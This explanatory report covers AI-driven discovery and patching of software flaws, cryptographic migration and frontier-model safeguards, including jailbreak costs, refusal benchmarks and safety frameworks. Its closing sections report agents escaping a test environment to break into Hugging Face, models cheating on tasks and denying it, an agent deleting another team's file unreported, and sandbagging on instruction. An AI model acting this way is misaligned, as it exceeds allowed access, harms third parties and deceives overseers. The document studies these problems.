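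The new standards might need replacing too. On November 30, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematical basis of two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research found no practical attack, and NIST remains confident in both. Open testing has eliminated weaker designs before. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of review, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST has since chosen a backup for ML-KEM that relies on different mathematics, and one of its 2024 signature standards already does.

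Backup algorithms help only if engineers can install them quickly. In its advisory, the NSA therefore asks organizations to list where they use public-key cryptography, and security specialists recommend designing systems so that their owners can replace algorithms. Engineers also have to disable the weak algorithms. The export settings found in 2015 left users exposed even after strong encryption was added, because their software still accepted the weak kind.

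## Software flaws: finding and repairing them before attackers do

When a cryptographic method fails, engineers have to replace it everywhere. Most software flaws need smaller repairs. If a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, for example, attackers can use the mistake to take over the machine, but changing a few lines of code fixes it. Software is therefore a good test of the prediction that defenders win once they have found most of the flaws. Since AI became good at finding flaws in early 2026, defenders have found far more than before, but repairs have not kept up for much of the world's software.

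### The life of a flaw

A flaw starts as a mistake in new code and can go unnoticed for years. In April 2026 an AI model found one that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Anthropic reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Whoever discovers a flaw can exploit it, sell it, or report it to the program's maintainers, who write and publish a repair, called a patch. The patch protects only the users who install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

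Attackers and defenders first race to find a flaw. A second race begins when the patch becomes public, because anyone can then compare the new code with the old to see what the mistake was. Attackers win this race if they strike before users update.

Defenders often prove that a flaw is real by building a working attack, so the same tools are useful to attackers and defenders. AI companies therefore restrict who can use their strongest tools. OpenAI's program for defenders, Daybreak, has two levels of access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general model completed 1.5 percent of a set of advanced hacking requests, while a specialized model for vetted researchers completed 95 percent. The general model still did better on two of four tests of skill, so refusals account for much of the difference. Anthropic moved to three levels of access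 in October 2026, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### Firefox before and after AI

The web browser Firefox has the clearest record of what changed. Its maker, Mozilla, repaired 258 security flaws in 2025, about 21 a month with no upward trend, according to monthly figures reproduced by Willison. It repaired 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

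The rise began when Anthropic tried its models on Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model searches one file at a time and must produce a test that triggers the suspected flaw. This filtered out most of the plausible but false reports that had made earlier AI tools useless. In April, Mozilla switched to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public.

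Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 repairs. Mythos found 271 flaws that Mozilla repaired in a single release, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos, a third with other models, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until it crashes. AI therefore found roughly 345 of the 423. The remaining 80 or so, some of which outsiders presumably also found with AI, are still more than three times the old monthly average.

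Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity. One such flaw is rarely enough to take over a user's computer, because Firefox has several layers of protection. The logs also recorded the model's repeated attempts to get past one of those layers by a route that had once worked for human researchers. Every attempt failed, because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser instead of repairing its flaws one by one. A redesign like this also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

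The repairs took a lot of work. More than 100 people contributed code to the April effort. By November, security repairs took up 27 percent of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google's Chrome team repaired 429 flaws in June, a record for that browser. Mozilla and Google have the resources for this work, but few other software projects do.

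### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to its Mythos model so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but gives no total for repairs.

Better figures exist for open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in such software. The table compares the first count with the latest.

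| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6-fold |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 3.4-fold |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5-fold |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2-fold |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5-fold |

In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Discoveries grew between May and November partly because Anthropic's May count covered only Mythos, while its November count included other Claude models.

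The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog of reports without a known patch also grew, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived.

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most maintainers were still within the 90 days they are normally allowed, some patches had gone uncounted, and many maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those reports would still lack a patch. Some of them don't need one, because they were mistaken or described harmless bugs.

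Sources disagree about how many of the reports were mistaken. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of those they checked, but Anthropic sends most of its reports directly to maintainers without that check. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to judge the rest, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Part of the disagreement arises because the firms count a real bug as confirmed even if the maintainers consider it harmless. Claude's severity ratings are also too high. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. However, Google's analysis found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to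 let an attacker run code remotely, as Kovacs reports in *Google* (2026).

The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched by May and that Anthropic asks the public to trust it. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each reported flaw so that outsiders can later check that it has not changed its description, but the fingerprint does not show that the flaw is real or serious. The records are also inconsistent. In November, VulnCheck counted only 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, against 629 on its dashboard. By either figure, maintainers had patched fewer than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

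### Why repair has become the limit

Repair is much faster when an organization owns the code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Business customers using a Claude tool patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. These figures can't be compared directly with the open-source ones because an "issue" can be as simple as a bad setting. But a company can assign staff to fix its own code, while a volunteer who maintains a library used by thousands of companies may have only a few free evenings. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

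The AI companies have responded by helping to repair flaws as well as find them. OpenAI turned Daybreak toward automatic patching in June, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme in which security engineers check the AI's findings and help maintainers fix them. OpenAI has published examples of what its models found, including more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel, but the August announcement gave no total for repairs. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security in August, according to TNW (2026). Part of it will go to designs that rule out whole classes of attack. AI can write patches, but someone who understands the program still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the large number of AI-found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

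Anthropic is also shortening the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and other flaws after 45, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The old deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay secret for a long time because few people would find the same one, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). That assumption looks increasingly wrong, since VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November.

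A shorter deadline pressures maintainers who have been ignoring reports, but it cannot speed up those already working as fast as they can. A serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers can therefore meet a 30-day deadline if they have one report, but not if they have 20 and handle them one after another. If the deadline passes without a patch, publishing the flaw helps attackers more than users.

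### What attackers have done so far

Google's Mandiant unit found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 days in 2021–2022 and 5 days in 2023. AI cannot explain most of that fall, because it could not yet help attackers much.

The number of published flaws also rose about 20 percent in 2025, to 48,000. At that rate, 2026 would have had about 58,000, but VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by November 9, a pace of about 109,000 for the year. AI is the obvious explanation for most of the difference, although the count does not record how people found each flaw. The count also covers only known flaws, many of which had been in the code for years.

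Attackers use few of the flaws that become public. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added about 240 to its list of flaws known to have been exploited, roughly one for every 200 published. VulnCheck found attacks on two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which is also about one in 200. VulnCheck treats this low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the similar rates suggest that these flaws may be no less useful to attackers than any others. The comparison is rough, since VulnCheck keeps its own list and two cases are very few. The number could also be low because defenders patched the flaws in time.

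A shortage of labor may have held attackers back. About 4,000 flaws received the top severity rating in 2025, roughly 17 times as many as CISA added to its list of exploited flaws. AI could close that gap by reducing the labor needed to develop attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working attacks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Google reports catching a criminal group that planned a large attack on a previously unknown flaw, using code that Google believes AI helped to develop.

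An experiment with Firefox shows how dangerous the second race has become. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, the repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For each of six releases in September and October, the model built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000 in all, and similar attacks on Chrome failed. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Even so, publishing a repair a week before users receive it now gives attackers a cheap opportunity. Both browsers have moved to weekly updates, and Ament and colleagues suggest keeping repairs private until they are ready to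 ship.

Financial losses are a poor measure of these effects. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but more than four-fifths of the 2024 total came from fraud, which usually doesn't require a software flaw. Figures for 2026 will also have to include that fall's outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere, which Matthews (2026) mentions in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. There is good evidence that AI has increased the discovery of flaws, and fairly good evidence that it makes attacks cheaper, but no reliable estimate yet of how much harm has changed.

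### Whether most flaws have been found

In the model described earlier, risk falls once defenders find most of the flaws, which is possible only if the supply is limited. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, thinks it is. He is quoted in TNW's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. If the flaws are ordinary and survived only because nobody had time to look for them, better models may not uncover a large supply of stranger ones.

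The online essay mentioned earlier, on AI and software flaws, roughly estimates that Mythos and earlier methods had found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they examined, so no later model would find as many old flaws as Mythos did. If Mozilla's 423 repairs to Firefox in April were 70 to 80 percent of the total, about 105 to 180 flaws were left. In late October, Firefox 159 repaired another 167, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). That article credits OpenAI's tools, although OpenAI reports finding only 81. This one release repaired about as many flaws as the estimate implies were left in April, and Mozilla had made other repairs in the months between. Either the estimate was too high for Firefox, or new code has added flaws since April.

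Discovery does not look close to saturation elsewhere. Anthropic's count of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 in the eight weeks to November 2, after growing by about 3,100 in the previous 15 weeks. Much of that growth probably came from scanning more projects, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in each. Better models may also keep increasing the number of flaws that AI can find. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic says Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws than its predecessor.

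Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is repaired. If 94 percent of Anthropic's 37,966 possible flaws are real, maintainers have patched less than 2 percent of the real ones. Firefox may be past the peak of the curve, but most open-source software has probably not reached it.

The other uncertainty is how fast new code is adding flaws. Suppose a program gains ten flaws a month and each stays open for six months, so 60 are open at any time. Cutting the repair time to one month reduces that to ten. But if AI helps programmers write five times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the number rises back to 50. Nobody has good figures for the industry as a whole, though there are individual warnings. The firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The software follows a standard that dates only from November 2024, and Matthews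 reports that many of the flaws remain unpatched. The best remedy is to search code before releasing it, when repairs are easy to make and reveal nothing to attackers. Mozilla plans to scan every change to Firefox in this way.

### Who gains in the long run

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collects nine arguments that AI will favor offense and nine that it will favor defense. The two sides have their advantages at different stages, so counting arguments cannot settle the question. Defenders do best before software is released, because they have the source code, can search it first, and can make repairs that reach every future user. Once the software is in use, attackers have the advantage because they choose the target and the moment, and lose little if an attempt fails. AI also makes it worthwhile to break into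 small businesses that were never worth a skilled hacker's time, and many such break-ins rely on stolen passwords rather than software flaws.

The online essay predicts that AI will keep helping attackers carry out break-ins, so its forecast that defenders will win after a difficult transition applies only to the race to find and fix software flaws. Google's security leadership expects something similar. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (DeSouza, 2026) predicts that code will become harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk". Josh Aas, who heads ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, is less sure. He writes in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that nobody knows which side will gain. The optimists' forecast is plausible for software with well-funded maintainers and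 automatic updates, such as browsers, but much of the software in factories, hospitals and homes has neither.

Many routers, cameras, medical devices and industrial controllers never receive updates. Some have no way to install them, some makers have gone out of business, and some operators fear that an update will stop a machine they depend on. Releasing a patch can put these devices at greater risk, because it reveals a flaw that will remain unfixed for as long as they are in use.

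Suppose a million devices share a flaw and 20 percent of them will never be updated. If attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw by themselves, keeping it secret exposes 50,000 devices on average, while publishing a patch exposes 200,000. If AI raises the attackers' chance to 50 percent, secrecy exposes 500,000 on average, so publishing is better. Publishing is safer whenever the share of devices that never update is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. AI makes publishing the right choice more often, but the 200,000 devices that never update are still exposed.

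If there is no patch, owners can disconnect such devices from the internet or put them behind a filter, and eventually replace them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to supply security updates, generally for at least five years, for most connected products they put on the market from December 2027. Devices sold before then will mostly remain as they are.

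## AI models: safeguards that must grow with capability

A general-purpose AI model can help write a patch for a flawed program, but it can also help attack that program or plan an experiment with a virus, and its developer cannot know in advance what each customer will use it for. But the developer controls who can use the model until its release, so several AI companies have written rules about how much protection a model needs before it becomes public. The rules resemble biosafety levels, which require stronger barriers for more dangerous pathogens.

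### From a test to a release decision

A developer tests a new model on tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. It compares the results with a capability threshold it set beforehand. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add certain safeguards before releasing it, even if that delays the release.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk and recommends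 whether to release the model.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. It had also begun rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The old rules may well have needed rewriting, but rules don't constrain a company very much if it can rewrite them when its own model approaches the threshold.

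Safety concerns sometimes cause delays. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Anthropic's rules have changed too. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but the company had installed the required safeguards and confirmed that the model did not need stronger ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it could not install adequate safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026)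 announced in February, softened that promise and gave more weight to published Risk Reports. Since April, an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of those reports.

A threshold is useful only if tests can show when a model has crossed it, and this is getting harder to show. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second Risk Report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, meaning models did too well for the scores to be informative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's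 early-warning threshold. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and rising computing costs leave testers with too little time and money.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Other industries often limit risk itself. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

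Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare such limits with the capability thresholds that AI companies use. They call capability an "imperfect proxy for risk", because harm also depends on how many malicious people can use a model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. They observed that companies then mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely such harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, since an attacker may lack access to the model or face good defenses.

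Koessler and colleagues suggest working backward from a limit on acceptable risk. The company or a regulator sets this limit, maps the ways a model could cause harm, and finds the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That level informs the capability threshold.

Safeguards have to improve along with the model, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model may add at most one biological attack per 1,000 years, that 200 people a year seek its help with an attack, and that its help raises each person's chance of success by one in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.02 attacks a year, 20 times the limit, so safeguards must stop 95 percent of these people from getting help. If a better model raises each person's chance by one in 1,000 instead, safeguards must stop 99.5 percent.

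The trouble with this method is that nobody knows the real equivalent of the 200 people. Safeguards on the first model would need to stop only half of them if there were 20, but 99.5 percent if there were 2,000. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates, so they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. That seems sensible, because outsiders can repeat a capability test but can hardly check a guess about the number of would-be attackers.

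### What a model adds to existing tools

Another approach is to estimate marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a ladder on which an attacker already has some rungs, AI supplies others, and some are still missing. A tester should ask how much closer the model brings that attacker to causing harm, not only whether it can do a certain task.

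The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, ran an experiment of this kind. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some using AI models and others only the internet. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

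The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it does not mean that people with AI were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply that 34 percent of the AI group did, or 3.4 times the rate. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply 82 percent, or about 1.6 times the rate.

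Writing a protocol is also much easier than carrying it out. The institute reports that in its internal studies, beginners with access to an AI model could complete hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The first result is a reason for concern, but the second is weaker evidence that the model helped, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder.

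Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on what a model is compared with. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, each release may seem to add almost no risk. But if each of 20 releases helps attackers 5 percent more than the one before, the last helps them about 2.7 times as much as the model available before the first. Comparing every model with the internet alone avoids this problem, but exaggerates what one company could prevent by withholding its own model. Developers would do better to report both comparisons.

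### What safeguards cost legitimate users

The simplest safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. The nonprofit SecureBio measures how well this works in biology. For its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts wrote 542 questions. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the other 144, which are harmless, for everyone. Among the 52 models SecureBio tested, the share of hazardous questions refused ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent.

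Most models answered nearly all of the harmless questions, and even the most cautious answered 75 percent. Models that refused more of the hazardous questions answered somewhat fewer of the harmless ones, but the trade-off is not fixed. After Google changed its safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30 percent more hazardous questions without refusing more harmless ones. Mistaken refusals mostly involved questions close to dangerous subjects, so a vaccine researcher may run into them every day, while an ordinary student will rarely notice them.

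Many companies add classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. Classifiers use extra computing power, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent overhead, according to Constantin's article on the company's safety rules. They also block some legitimate requests. If a service handles a billion requests a day and its classifiers wrongly block one in 10,000, 100,000 legitimate requests fail every day. Monitoring also reduces privacy, particularly if staff review flagged conversations. And if a classifier is much weaker than the model it monitors, it may be unable to interpret everything the model does, so a better model may need a better and more expensive monitor.

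Verified access avoids some of these refusals by letting approved users do more than the public can. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this with their strongest tools for finding software flaws. The burden falls on people who cannot easily prove who they are or why they need the tool, such as independent researchers and students. Verification also cannot detect a trusted person's bad intentions. Bruce Ivins, the apparent sender of the anthrax letters, worked in biodefense and would presumably have passed such a check.

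All of these measures depend on protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without any monitoring. Most of the burden of guarding weights falls on the developer, whose staff have to work under tighter security, and customers may not notice it. Developers of open-weight models give up this protection so that anyone can study and adapt the model. The UK institute finds that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its monitors, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses in downloaded copies.

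### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A more promising safeguard for open-weight models is to keep them from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch and comparing those trained on filtered data with those trained on unfiltered data. The filtering used several stages to remove text related to biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

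The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models remained substantially resistant after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much training as was withstood by models protected only after their main training.

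The protection has a large gap, because filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from general biology, and a test on small models cannot rule this out. In December 2025 the UK institute was still unsure how precise and effective the method would be in practice.

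Data removal is also harder than refusal training to undo for legitimate users. A company can lift a refusal for a verified vaccine researcher, but if the model never learned the information, the company would have to train a second model or supply the information separately. This drawback may be acceptable for an open-weight model, since no other safeguard is likely to last once people have downloaded it.

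Refusal tests can miss the safety benefit of keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model. SecureBio found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the hazardous questions. But a model that answers such questions badly because it lacks that knowledge may pose less danger than one that usually refuses and occasionally gives an excellent answer.

### How hard safeguards are to defeat

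The UK institute's experts have found a universal weakness, one that lets a user obtain forbidden answers to many kinds of request, in every system they have tested. Finding one now takes more effort, at least in the best-defended systems. When the experts tested safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, they needed 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second.

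This roughly fortyfold increase in effort does not mean that risk fell fortyfold. A determined expert could complete seven hours of work in a day, although the institute expects a beginner to need far longer. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found the same model's safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to defeat. Some recent systems from other developers were still vulnerable to basic, widely known methods.

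Tests in 2026 found similar differences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to defeat the safeguards of four leading models. The estimates range from $58 to more than $14,000. The upper figure is a minimum because FAR.AI found no universal weakness in the two strongest models. But the estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and an expert might spend less.

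The security startup Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt with its test attacks gets past a model's safeguards. The table shows results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models released in November 2026. The last two columns are calculations that treat repeated attempts as independent.

| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, 10 attempts | Biological misuse, 100 attempts |
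|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

Real attempts are not independent. A model that has resisted one attack will probably resist a similar one, so the last two columns are likely too high. Those columns still show why companies should watch accounts as well as individual messages. If OpenAI banned a user of GPT-6.2 Astra after ten suspicious attempts, that person's chance of success would be 25 percent instead of 95 percent, unless they could easily open another account.

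An attacker can also switch to another company's model. If the safeguards on four equally capable models fail in 1, 1, 1 and 50 percent of attempts, the average failure rate is about 13 percent, but an attacker who knows which model is weakest will succeed half the time. Improving the safeguards on the other three would barely reduce the risk from that attacker. SecureBio makes the same argument about open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

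### Capable models are not automatically better protected

The UK institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attack, though a more capable model might be expected to be better at recognizing harmful requests and resisting manipulation. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences in robustness.

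The comparison covers models from different developers and mainly concerns attacks on AI agents, so it does not show how robustness changes as one company improves its own models. According to the institute, protection depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it. The 2026 results fit that explanation, since the cost of defeating leading models from the same period varied more than a hundredfold.

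A developer that invests enough in safeguards can make its model much harder to misuse, so residual risk need not rise with inherent risk. But improving the model will not make up for a lack of that investment. If a developer doubles a model's usefulness to attackers and leaves its safeguards equally likely to fail, residual risk doubles as well.

Developers also lack a shared rule for how much investment in safeguards is enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as capability grows. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that some developers already use. Such a standard would help most with the weakest models, but the leading companies could not use it to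 decide how much protection their next model needs.

### When the model itself causes harm

Safeguards against misuse do little to prevent a model from causing harm that no user wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. That same month, Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five leading models in a UK institute study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

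Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary work. It runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied among Google's models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

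One of the most capable models cheated least, so cheating evidently does not have to rise with capability. But, as with other automated systems, the total number of incidents can still rise if people give the agents much more work. More capable agents can also do more damage when they cheat, because people trust them with more important systems.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether such misconduct could become catastrophic. Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models' misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behavior of their own, was low as of July 2026. The reviewers, who work at METR, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate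 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions. The review's conclusion matters because the protection from limited ability disappears as models improve. If limited ability is the main reason risk is low, the same safeguards would leave more risk with each stronger model. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

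### From test scores to harm in the world

A bad test score can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it measures only how the model responded to certain prompts. Residual risk also depends on how many people attempt misuse, whether the model's answers are correct, and what other barriers remain. The UK institute cautions that when a model answers harmful questions, this may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use. An attacker might also fail at a later step, for example because a company refuses a DNA order.

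A good score can be misleading too. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. According to the blog post on its Risk Report, Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Scores also go out of date. During the three months SecureBio took to finish its study, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer hazardous questions, and customers and regulators who relied on the first results would not have known.

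Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK institute reports that models can sometimes tell tests from real use, and that some can deliberately do worse when instructed to. As of December 2025 it had not caught a model doing so without instruction, but its detection methods became less accurate on more complex tasks, where a deliberate failure is harder to distinguish from a real one.

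Average rates are least informative about rare disasters. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 programming sessions. The costliest 1 percent of sessions accounted for 20 percent of the total, and the costliest 10 percent for 57 percent. Under the two statistical distributions that best fit the data, the worst session in a sample 10,000 times as large would typically cost about $10,000 under one and $760,000 under the other. It is impossible to tell from the existing sessions which forecast is right, and training that removes common, low-cost mistakes could improve the average score without changing either forecast.

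Nobody can yet calculate a risk elasticity for AI models from this evidence. Tests roughly measure capability and some safeguards, but nobody has a reliable count of attempted misuse, and the worst outcomes have not happened. The results support the narrower conclusion that some developers have made their models much harder to misuse while also making them more capable.

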